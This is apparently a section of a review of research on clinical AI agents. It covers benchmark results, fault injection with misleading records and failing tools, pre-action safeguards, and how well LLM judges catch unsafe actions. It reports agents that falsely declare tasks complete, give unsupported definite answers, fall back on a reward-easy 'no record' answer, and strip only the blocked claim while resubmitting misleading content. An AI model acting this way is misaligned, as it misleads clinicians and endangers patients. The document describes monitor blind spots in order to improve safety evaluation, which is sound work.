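*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in August 2026 on 750 cases in which the agent reads records but places no orders. In each case, the agent investigates a question about a real, de-identified hospital record, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or say that the question can't be settled, either because data are missing or because the evidence is medically ambiguous.

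| System | Correct answers | Correct answers without a forbidden shortcut | Yes or no given when the record could not settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% |

The forbidden shortcuts are inferences that clinicians ruled out in advance, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. An agent that uses one can still reach the right answer by luck, so the second column of percentages is lower than the first.

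The last column measures unsupported certainty, which means giving a definite answer when the system should have abstained. All 16 systems in the study were more likely to make this error than to abstain when the record contained the answer. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen that the hospital had never tested for infection. Thirteen systems gave a definite answer, and seven of these claimed that infection had been excluded.

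Chatrath and colleagues also used an LLM judge to check claims in the agents' reports against the evidence cited for them. The evidence supported 97% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims and 88% of Opus 5's. Most of the remaining claims went beyond the evidence rather than contradicting it. Opus 5 covered 84% of the findings that each case required, compared with 77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so there may be a trade-off between completeness and accuracy.

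These scores are approximate because the answer key likely contains some errors. Three models, including GPT-5.5, voted on the correct answer to each case, which could favor GPT-5.5 in the ranking. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the key in 64 of 70 cases. When two clinicians reviewed the same case, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, so a score of 76% is closer to expert performance than it would be if experts always agreed.

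### Variation between identical runs

An agent can also give different results for the same patient and request. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each on two small open models, and compared the orders rather than the grades. With moderate randomness in its output, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, the clinical content differed between runs, such as the dose, the recorded value or the test.

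With the model's randomness set close to zero, its orders still differed between runs in 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any, but their clinical content no longer did. Many of the differences were in where the order went in the record system. The models in this study passed fewer than a third of their runs, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. The more general lesson is that identical grades can hide different behavior. In 22 of the 43 tasks, every run received the same failing grade even though the agent had done materially different things.

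Stronger models answer more consistently, but the answers they repeat are often wrong. Chatrath and colleagues ran several systems three times on 148 of their cases, a subset with a larger share of cases that could not be settled from the record. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in all three runs in 78% of cases, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. A hospital that ran the agent three times and trusted it whenever the answers matched would still accept many errors.

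### Training agents to use tools

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can lower some of these error rates considerably. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions from patient records. The model had one tool that fetched a patient's records of a given type and another that ran Python code on them.

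In training, the model attempts each question eight times, and an LLM judge marks every attempt 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The software then computes a score, called the advantage, for each attempt:

advantage = (mark − average of the eight marks) ÷ standard deviation of the eight marks

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. When all eight attempts get the same mark, there is nothing to compare, and leaving out such questions raised the final accuracy from 62% to 77%.

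The untrained model answered 20% of the 424 test questions correctly. o4-mini, an older commercial model, scored 47%, and GLM-5, a far larger open model, scored 59%. A physician who checked answers from one training run agreed with the judge on 96% of them.

Training also changed the pattern of errors. Before training, the model gave at least one correct answer in five tries on 47% of questions, more than twice its single-try accuracy. After training, it did so on 80%, barely above its single-try accuracy of 77%. The model had become reliable on most questions, and most of its remaining errors recurred when it tried again.

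Knorr and colleagues tested the model only on reading records, using a server with 100 patients. They think the model learned that server's conventions, and another hospital may store the same facts differently. The model first learned to say that no matching record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward and the correct answer to 110 of the test questions. It later got better at the other questions, but an agent that never improved past that first stage could tell a doctor that a patient has no recorded allergies when the chart lists one.

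There is less evidence on training agents to act. Bedi and colleagues trained a model to imitate successful runs on 100 of their administrative tasks. It then completed 40% of the other 35 tasks (about 14), up from 17% (about six). This is encouraging, but the test was small and used the same simulated systems as the training.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which initially missed 89.6% of necessary referrals. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this to 83.6%, but under that method a large enough reward for correct diagnoses can outweigh the penalty for unsafe decisions. The researchers therefore tried a version that treats safety as a limit and adjusts the penalty during training. The model still missed 82.1% of referrals, although its diagnostic accuracy rose from 40.4% to 52.2%. Looking up a fact may be easier to train than judging when to hand a patient over, because it has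 a clear right answer.

### Harm, correction and human performance

Simulated records do not show how much harm an agent would do. No one takes the drugs it orders, and its mistakes do not change the patient's condition. PhysicianBench's main score counts a missing follow-up date and a dangerous prescription the same, because either one fails the task. Estimating harm would require grading the severity of each error and finding out how many errors reach a patient.

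That second number depends on clinicians, who are mostly absent from these tests. In a hospital, a pharmacist might question the fludrocortisone, or a nurse might notice that nobody had booked the cardiology appointment. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) is somewhat closer to practice because its agents must handle a doctor's unstated requests and a patient's ambiguous answers. It concludes that even the strongest models are far from reliable as assistants. But simulated conversations cannot measure how often a busy doctor would catch an agent's mistake. The simulations are also easier than practice in some ways, because their tools usually work unless researchers deliberately make them fail.

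The overall scores also cannot be used to tell whether agents make more errors for some groups of patients. Liu and colleagues break their results down by specialty and type of task, and they altered patients' demographic details to protect privacy. PhysicianBench in its current form is therefore poorly suited to measuring dataset bias.

The most important omission is a human baseline. Liu and colleagues had physicians review the tasks but report no scores for physicians attempting them. Doctors also forget monitoring plans and follow-up dates, and they would surely fail some of the tasks under all-or-nothing grading. They might complete 60% of the tasks or 95%, so it is hard to say how far behind them a score of 46% is.

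At least one study directly compares agents with physicians on diagnosis. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (November 2026) tested agents on real emergency visits for chest pain. The agents had to request each examination, test and scan, and saw its estimated price. The newer models could exceed physicians' accuracy at reasonable cost, though agents still disobeyed some instructions, repeated actions and missed critical information. Because the graded result was a list of diagnoses, the study doesn't provide a physician baseline for orders, notes and referrals. A comparable baseline would require physicians to do the PhysicianBench tasks in the same test record, under the same graders.

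## Experiments with false records, failed tools and checks before each action

Most tests of clinical agents in simulated records use accurate charts and working tools, but hospitals cannot count on either. Some researchers therefore use fault injection, deliberately adding a known error to a test to see how the agent responds. Several of their studies also test a pre-action check, a rule or model that inspects a state-changing action and can block it before the software carries it out. These checks have usually reduced errors without eliminating them, and one made some agents worse.

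### False details in a prompt

In the simplest experiments, researchers give a language model a false detail and no tools. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented detail. These details included a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*.

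The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Across six models, the rates ranged from 50% to 82%. A prompt designed to prevent hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models' randomness to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors were not random.

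Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-5. Without a warning, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. With a single cautionary prompt, its rate fell to 7.67%.

A warning takes very little effort to add, so developers of clinical agents should probably include one. But an invented test such as serum neurostatin is relatively easy to spot, because it appears nowhere in the large amount of medical text a model is trained on. False details in real charts are usually more ordinary. If a letter puts a patient's collapsed lung on the wrong side, a model cannot detect the error from general medical knowledge.

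The rates also depend heavily on what researchers count as a hallucination. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which contained a false detail, such as an invented bracket system. By the broadest definition, 89.8% of the 500 answers contained a hallucination, most often a citation that the researchers could not verify. Only 13.0% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed account of a nonexistent protocol.

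The five models also differed less in their rates of serious error, which ranged from 10% to 16%, than in their rates of hallucination of any kind, which ranged from 73% to 100%. Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity categories themselves and did not count an answer as serious if it hedged about an invented protocol, so 13% is not a precise estimate of potential harm. Still, serious errors were so much rarer than hallucinations overall that a high hallucination rate is poor evidence of how often patients would be harmed.

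### Records with the wrong patient's details

False details can do more damage when an agent copies them into a chart. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested this with real emergency-department records from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. Agents had to read the diagnosis codes in the headers of ten visits by one patient and store them in the patient's record. If they were uncertain, they could enter "UNKNOWN" or store nothing. The researchers tampered with one of the ten visits by swapping in another patient's entire header, changing one digit of the medical record number, or altering the age.

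GPT-4.1 entered "UNKNOWN" in 17.4% of runs with a swapped header and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out responses in 12.6% of cases. These models are now old. Their task was to copy codes rather than to verify identities, so a more explicit instruction might have improved the results. This check may also not need a language model. Ordinary software can compare two record numbers before every write and will catch a single changed digit as reliably as a completely different number.

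Attackers can also plant hostile instructions in material a model reads, and *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* found that commercial models were highly vulnerable to such instructions.

### Misleading documents in a radiology department

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, radiologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin studied a more ordinary problem, plausible documents that happen to be misleading. They tested two kinds of pre-action check on recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol.

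The radiologists prepared 48 synthetic cases, 16 for each of three tasks. The agent had to record whether anyone had told the referring doctor about a finding, prepare the radiology section for a tumor board (a meeting where specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment), or update the status of a recommended follow-up. For 43 of the cases, they made a second version by adding a misleading statement to one document. In one case, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the left, while the department's report put it on the right. In another, a referring doctor called a pulmonary embolism "known" although no earlier scan was available.

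Six agents worked through all 91 versions under each of three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes. Every agent had the same cautious instructions to preserve the certainty of its sources, cite current documents, and file a request for clarification if the records did not settle a question.

The first level of protection checked only basic permissions, such as whether the agent's role allowed the action. The second level added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, that each cited document existed, was current and belonged to the right examination, and that the record contained evidence for any claim that someone had communicated a finding. The rules also rejected any claim about status that no rule covered.

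The third level added an LLM checker, the open model Gemma-4-31B, which ran on the hospital's own server. It read every action that had passed the rules, along with all the documents the agent could open. It looked for unsupported certainty, wrong time references, unresolved contradictions and important omissions. When either layer blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice.

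A program that used no language model scored each statement the agent saved by comparing it with a reference that three radiologists had agreed on. Errors that could immediately affect the patient's care, such as naming the wrong side for a finding that needs treatment, counted as high-severity.

| Protection | Episodes with a high-severity error (95% confidence interval) | Original cases | Cases with a misleading statement | Tasks completed correctly |
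|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% (12.7–26.2) | 14.9% | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% (11.0–22.3) | 11.5% | 21.6% | 63.4% |
| Permissions, rules and LLM checker | 13.2% (8.0–18.4) | 8.3% | 17.4% | 64.9% |

The confidence intervals overlap, largely because some cases were much harder than others. Comparing the same cases under different levels of protection removes most of that variation. In this comparison, the error rate was 2.8 percentage points lower with the rules (95% confidence interval from 6.1 points lower to 0.5 points higher), which is compatible with no effect. Adding the LLM checker lowered it by a further 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). Together, the two layers lowered it by 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5), a reduction of about a third.

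These averages across the six agents come from an exploratory analysis, and the study was too small to show a clear effect for any single agent. The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards did. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Sonnet may have had a slight advantage because another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, although the radiologists revised them all.

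### An embolism that nobody had reported

One episode shows how a fixed rule can work. A routine CT scan to follow up a patient's enlarged aorta unexpectedly showed a central pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the main arteries of the lungs, with signs of strain on the heart. There was no record that anyone had told the referring doctor about the clot. The misleading document was a report on a chest X-ray from the previous day, which noted that someone had communicated a different finding, fluid around the lung, by telephone.

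The agent, GLM-5.3, spent its first nine tool calls reading the task rules and the patient's documents. On the tenth, it tried to save a summary of the CT scan. It correctly recorded that nobody had communicated the embolism, but it also listed the fluid seen on the X-ray as communicated in person. A doctor reading this entry might have assumed that the referring doctor already knew the results of the CT scan.

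A fixed rule blocked the summary because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. The agent removed the statement on its next call, filed an urgent request to inform the referring doctor of the embolism, and reported that the task was complete. With only permissions in place, the same agent never filed that request, so nothing it did would have prompted anyone to tell the doctor.

The rule prevented this error just by comparing the examination in the summary with the one in the cited report, which required no knowledge of embolisms. But the researchers picked this episode because the safeguard worked, and many others went less smoothly.

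### Why the agents went wrong

Agents usually opened the misleading documents and then misjudged them. They opened the altered document in 83% of episodes, whether or not the episode ended in a high-severity error. In the cases with a misleading statement, agents wrote 268 statements that were high-severity errors, of which 156 (58%) cited the altered document as their source. For another 83, the agent had opened the document but did not cite it. Agents wrote only 29 without opening it, and MiniMax M3 wrote 21 of those.

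Telling the agents to read more of the record would therefore have prevented few of these errors. The agents needed better judgment about which source to rely on, such as whether the department's own report should outweigh a letter from another hospital.

The same finding helps explain why the fixed rules had so little effect. They can check that a document exists, is current and concerns the right examination, but a document can pass all these checks and still be wrong. The LLM checker is meant to catch errors of content, but a plausible false statement can mislead it too. When the researchers replaced Gemma with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents, high-severity errors did not fall (estimated change +2.1 points, confidence interval −4.3 to 8.4).

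Even when the documents were consistent, the agents made high-severity errors in 14.9% of episodes. Across the whole study, 55% of high-severity violations arose in the final completion report rather than in the written document. For instance, an agent might declare a task finished without filing a required clarification request. The Charité team suggests requiring human confirmation before a task closes.

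### Harmless actions that the checks blocked

Most of the actions that the safeguards blocked would have done no harm. With the rules alone, 125 of 196 blocked actions (64%) agreed with the reference. When the LLM checker was added, 404 of 595 did (68%). Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from the rule that rejected any unfamiliar claim about status.

Compared with permissions alone, the two layers together prevented high-severity errors in roughly 34 of 546 episodes, with about 12 unnecessary blocks for each of those 34. This ratio somewhat understates the safeguards' benefit, since they also stopped less serious errors. Unnecessary blocks caused little trouble in the simulation because the agent could revise the action and try again. If a hospital sent each blocked action to a member of staff instead, the checks could create a good deal of work.

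Unnecessary blocks can also stop useful work altogether. In the collapsed lung case, the safeguards blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times, each time without good reason. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without a high-severity error, but it never saved the summary.

Agents still made a high-severity error in 24% of the episodes in which the safeguards had correctly blocked something. Sometimes the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content around it.

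The study used synthetic German-language cases in a single simulated department, so its percentages do not estimate error rates in practice. The relative effects are probably more informative, and they suggest that checks before each action are worth having but far from sufficient.

### Fixed rules in a general health record

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports a much larger effect from fixed rules, with violations falling to zero. The researchers tested GPT-5 on the 300 tasks of MedAgentBench. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they had language models write one. They then removed items that were infeasible or unrelated to the agent's behavior, which left 57 requirements. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 34 of these, mostly through simple checks such as validating a request or asking the user to confirm it.

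They then built 23 of the rules into the agent's tools. Without this enforcement, GPT-5 broke at least one rule in 39% of tasks when it wrote its own requests to the server, and in 23% when it used eight ready-made tools, one for each type of request. It broke these rules even though its prompt contained the full policy. A simulated user who tried to manipulate the agent into a violation succeeded in 62% to 78% of tasks, depending on the tools.

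With enforcement, the rate was necessarily zero in every condition, because the software rejects any request that breaks a rule. The rules did not stop the agent from doing its job. GPT-5 completed 67% of the ordinary tasks with the rules and 59% with the same ready-made tools but no rules. The researchers suggest that the error messages helped because they showed which rule the agent had broken, so it could try a safer alternative.

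This zero counts only violations of rules that the software enforces, so it is not comparable with the 16.7% in the radiology study, where radiologists counted every high-severity error, including those that no rule covered. The policy also came from language models rather than clinicians. The team left out ten enforceable rules, including rules on the right dosage units for different drugs, because it lacked the medical expertise to write them. Those rules may well matter more to patients than many of the ones it built.

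This approach can do little about hallucination. The researchers list "no hallucination" requirements among those that code cannot enforce, because a program generally cannot tell whether a sentence goes beyond the evidence. They suggest using a language model for such requirements and accepting that it will sometimes be wrong.

### Model checks on answers to patients

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind, CareGuardAI, on written answers to patients. It does not place orders or write to records, so the results apply only indirectly to agents that do.

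In CareGuardAI, a small model first sorts the patient's question by type of risk and, if important context is missing, asks multiple-choice questions about matters such as pregnancy or symptom severity. It uses the answers to choose safety instructions for GPT-4o-mini, which writes the reply. Two evaluators, both running on a small Llama model, then score the reply from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and the other for hallucination risk. CareGuardAI releases the reply if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it asks for up to three revisions and blocks the reply if none passes.

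On 466 difficult patient questions, the instructions from the first stage lowered the share of unsafe replies from 19.7% to 2.8%. The share fell most for prescription requests, from 57.7% to 11.3%. The later checks then led to revisions of at most 1.1% of replies across three sets of test questions. The full system produced replies that met both thresholds for 98.7% to 99.8% of questions, compared with 60% to 86.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone.

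Those last figures deserve some skepticism, because the thresholds rely on scores from the system's own evaluators. Nasarian and colleagues tested the hallucination evaluator on 200 samples from a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, where it achieved an AUROC of 77%, meaning it would give a random hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a random correct one about 77% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. The evaluator was weakest on plausible errors, which patients are also least likely to notice. Its scores cannot establish that more than 98% of replies are free of hallucinations.

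CareGuardAI may also count some safe replies as unsafe. In the main example, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without CareGuardAI, GPT-4o-mini's reply was that she should consult her healthcare provider, that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, and that regular or high doses are typically inadvisable. Nasarian and colleagues classify this as prescribing medication and give it a risk score of 4. The reply that CareGuardAI approved advised her to ask her obstetrician or midwife and left out the difference between low and regular doses. This reply is harder to misuse but less informative, so some of the measured gain in safety may come from giving patients less information.

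### Tools that fail

An agent can have an accurate chart and good judgment and still go wrong because a tool fails. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, built both a test of such failures and a safeguard against them. MedToolFault, the test, injects faults into tasks from MedAgentBench. Its server carries out the agents' orders, so the researchers could inspect what ended up in the chart. The faults fall into six classes:

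- interface drift, in which the server rejects a search term and expects a different one
- transient failure, in which a request fails with a temporary error
- stale or incomplete evidence, in which the server returns an outdated result or only part of the history
- patient mismatch, in which the response contains another patient's results
- provenance conflict, in which a preliminary result contradicts the authoritative one
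- ambiguous write, in which a request to change the record times out and the agent receives no confirmation

The ambiguous write is the most dangerous failure for an agent that places orders. Suppose the agent orders 30 mEq of potassium and the request times out. If the server saved the order before the connection failed, resending it creates a second order, and the patient could receive 60 mEq. If the server never saved it, the patient gets no potassium unless the agent resends the order. The error message is the same in both cases, so the agent has to check the record to know whether to resend.

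MedGuard, the safeguard, sits between the agent and the server and does this lookup automatically. Before a new order, it searches the chart for equivalent orders, and after a timeout it searches again. If it finds exactly one new order, it treats the first attempt as successful. If it finds none, it sends the order once more. If it finds several, or if the search itself fails, it leaves the outcome unresolved. For faults that affect reading, MedGuard corrects the search term, retries the request or fetches the authoritative results, and checks that they belong to the right patient.

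The main experiment covered eight small open models, one of them in two modes. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, has about 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the best current models have. Zhan and colleagues measured safe success, which requires a correct answer, the correct changes to the record and no forbidden changes. The models failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs with a fault on tasks they could solve when the tools worked. MedGuard raised safe success on those tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

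The best model, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, achieved safe success on 87.8% of all tasks when the tools worked and in 44.8% of runs with a fault. With MedGuard, it reached 88.6% despite the faults. In 60 runs where the server had saved the order before the timeout, the model created 51 duplicate orders when failed requests were simply retried, five on its own, and none with MedGuard.

To test whether instructions were enough, Zhan and colleagues gave some agents a checklist for verifying patients, evidence and orders, and access to the same lookups. The checklist raised Ministral-3-8B's safe success from 49.0% to 59.9%, but it did not help Qwen3.5-9B or GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers added for the follow-up experiments. All three did considerably better with MedGuard than with the checklist, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference. In a separate test that only required answering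 questions from records, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist for any of the four models, so the case for automatic checks is stronger when agents have to act.

### When the safeguard makes things worse

Safe success and the number of harmful changes to the record can rise together. Zhan and colleagues counted forbidden changes separately, as unsafe states. These include duplicate orders, orders for the wrong patient and orders with the wrong content. Each model had 202 runs with a fault on tasks that required a write.

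| Model | Safe success with faults, unguarded | Safe success with faults, MedGuard | Unsafe states, unguarded | Unsafe states, MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

The safe-success columns cover all 806 runs with a fault, including tasks that only required reading. Llama and Phi completed more tasks with MedGuard but also left more charts in an unsafe state, probably because an omitted order does not count as unsafe. A weak agent that gives up after an error changes nothing, but if MedGuard helps it past the error, it can go on to place a wrong order. MedGuard checks whether an order went through but not whether it was the right order. The problem may not be limited to weak models, since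 Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode also had more unsafe states with MedGuard.

MedGuard's handling of timeouts assumes that a saved order appears in the chart immediately and that nobody else is writing to the chart. To test the first assumption, the researchers hid the saved order from MedGuard's next search. All four models in this experiment failed all 60 of their runs. When a search finds no order, MedGuard sends the order again, so a delay in the record system can lead it to create a duplicate, the error it was designed to prevent.

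The second assumption is hard to guarantee on a ward, where several clinicians and programs may use the same chart. When another program placed an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard and in three without it. That is a large improvement, but half the runs still failed. A more reliable solution would probably have to be built into the record system. For example, if the server attached a unique identifier to each request, it could detect a repeated order and ignore it.

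MedGuard's clearest failure came in a set of new tasks in which agents had to act on data from a different source. In 732 runs with faults, MedGuard raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 519 to 726 but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 481 to 297. Qwen3.5-9B did worse with MedGuard even when the tools worked, succeeding in 69 of 138 runs compared with 125 without it.

Zhan and colleagues traced the lost runs to MedGuard's error messages. When Qwen3.5 sent an invalid search, MedGuard replaced the server's explanation of the error with a generic notice that verification had failed. The agent kept sending the same search and never placed the order. In the radiology study and the GPT-5 experiment, by contrast, agents learned why a check had blocked them, and their success rates did not fall. Zhan and colleagues have not tested a version of MedGuard that passes on the server's original message.

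On the same tasks, Qwen3.5's unsafe states fell from 12 to zero. A hospital that monitored only harmful changes to its records would have considered this a success, even though many patients would not have received the orders they needed.

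## Whether automated reviewers catch unsafe clinical actions

Developers often use an LLM judge to review a clinical agent's work because experts cannot read all of it. PhysicianBench uses a judge for part of its grading. Amazon's Health AI, an assistant for patients, has "auditor agents" that review its work in real time, according to HIT Consultant. A judge that misses errors in a test makes the agent look safer than it is. During care, a missed error can let a bad order go through even though it appears to have been checked.

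The main evidence for automated judges is their agreement with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, although it varied with the task, the scoring criteria and the model. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge classified an AI system's answers to surgical patients the same way as physicians 93.1% of the time, far more often than expected by chance. But when errors are rare, high overall agreement can hide missed ones. If 5% of answers were unsafe, a judge that approved every answer would still agree with the experts 95% of the time.

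In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models as judges of German clinical documents. In letters to cancer patients, the judge that found the most errors still missed 10% of the errors that experts had rated major or critical (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. All six judges were also biased towards AI-written text. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while one of the better judges did so in 66.3%. Pakull and colleagues conclude that judges can pick out documents for experts to check but should not work unsupervised.

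### Why detection rates mislead

An agent's actions are harder to review than a letter, because the final message may not reveal what went wrong. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this in a simulated customer-support desk by adding single errors to copies of correct runs. Four of the six types of error left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and this reply could not detect these errors. It flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them, depending on the type of error, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often.

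A smaller model told to check every step flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones.

Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called paired discrimination, which compares each faulty run with its correct twin:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct twins flagged

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 if it flags faulty and correct runs at the same rate, however many errors it appears to catch.

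### The fault-injection study of clinical actions

In November 2026, Ghafouri applied this measure to MedAgentBench. Two open models attempted its 300 tasks and 15 more that called for potassium or magnesium. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter set of fixed rules, and wrote scripts for some tasks that lacked a suitable run. This produced 193 correct runs.

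Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of one of eight types. A copy might multiply a potassium dose by ten, or keep an order but omit the lab lookup that should come before it. Six open-weight models, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, judged every run separately. Ghafouri also varied their input. The table shows their average results when instructed to examine each step.

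| What the judges saw | Paired discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

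When the judges saw only the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Under a more general instruction, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. A hospital that had a second model review only an agent's final answers would get many warnings that provided almost no protection.

Seeing the tool calls helped the judges, but seeing the record's responses made a larger difference to false alarms. This makes sense because a judge cannot tell whether a potassium order was right without seeing the potassium result. Judges who saw the full run averaged 0.75 across all faults. Changing the instructions moved the score by at most 0.10.

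### The errors that judges missed

When the judges could see the full run, they scored highest on wrong patients, doses, units and codes (0.83 to 0.93). They scored lowest (0.45) when the agent reported a value that contradicted the record, such as a potassium level of 2.3 when the lab result was 3.2.

Access to the agent's reasoning made these misquoted values harder for judges to catch, lowering the score by 0.18. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning could repeat the false value and so seem to confirm it. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations that judges gave for passing a run. In nine, the judge had noticed that the value contradicted the record but still classified the run as safe. Better instructions might partly correct these misses.

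Medical training did not make models better judges. MedGemma 27B, a medically tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Nine cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but medically tuned models also judged poorly in other tests. MedGemma caught only 13% of the harmful errors under one prompt in the study by Pakull and colleagues. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that another medically tuned model, OpenBioLLM-70B, was at or near chance at distinguishing complete clinical answers from incomplete ones.

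Judges flagged 80% of false completions. Judges did much worse in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which tested them on customer-service conversations. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65 (0.5 is guessing), even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple classifier trained on words and phrases reached an AUROC of 0.83.

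Ghafouri's runs lasted at most eight rounds, so a missing order was probably easier to notice than in a long conversation. Results on longer clinical tasks may be closer to the customer-service results. Ordinary software can compare the orders an agent reports with those it sent, and Ghafouri's fixed rules caught all 60 false completions.

### Combining judges with fixed rules

The judges, the rules and the benchmark's grader missed different errors.

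| Error | Faulty runs | Caught by the benchmark's grader | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misquoted | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
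| False completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped lab check because it looked only at the order and the answer, which were still correct. An agent that orders the right dose without checking the lab result is right by luck, so a benchmark that accepts such runs may overstate how safe the agent is. Checks were also skipped without any planted errors, in nine of the 587 ordinary runs that the grader accepted. In those nine, the agent correctly placed no order but broke a rule by never looking up the result that justified this.

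The grader also needs reference answers, which a hospital would not have for a new patient. The rules and the judges work without reference answers, and together they caught 97% of the faults. Adding more judges helped much less because the judges tended to miss the same errors. The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored about 0.85.

The 97% figure is probably optimistic. Every correct run in the experiment had already passed the fixed rules, so none could trigger a false alarm. Rules written for ten kinds of short task would also cover less of a hospital's work than of the experiment's.

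The study has other limits. Each faulty run contained one artificial error, whereas real agents may make several related ones, and all the tasks took place in one simulated record. Of the 34 correct runs with a medication order, 32 were scripted rather than produced by an agent. Only 12 faults fell in the top tier of potential harm, and the tiers came from fixed rules rather than clinicians' judgment. Ghafouri also did not test the strongest commercial models, which may be better judges.

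### False alarms when errors are rare

More than two-thirds of the runs in the main comparison were faulty. In a hospital, the share would hopefully be far smaller, and this changes what a warning means. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges, flagged 85% of the faulty runs and roughly 2.6% of the correct ones, the rate that Ghafouri's results imply. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and 1% of them are faulty. The judge would flag 85 of the 100 faulty actions and about 257 of the 9,900 correct ones, so the share of warnings that are real would be

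85 ÷ (85 + 257) ≈ 25%

If 5% of the actions were faulty, the share would be 63%. Warnings from the same judge are right less often as the agent improves.

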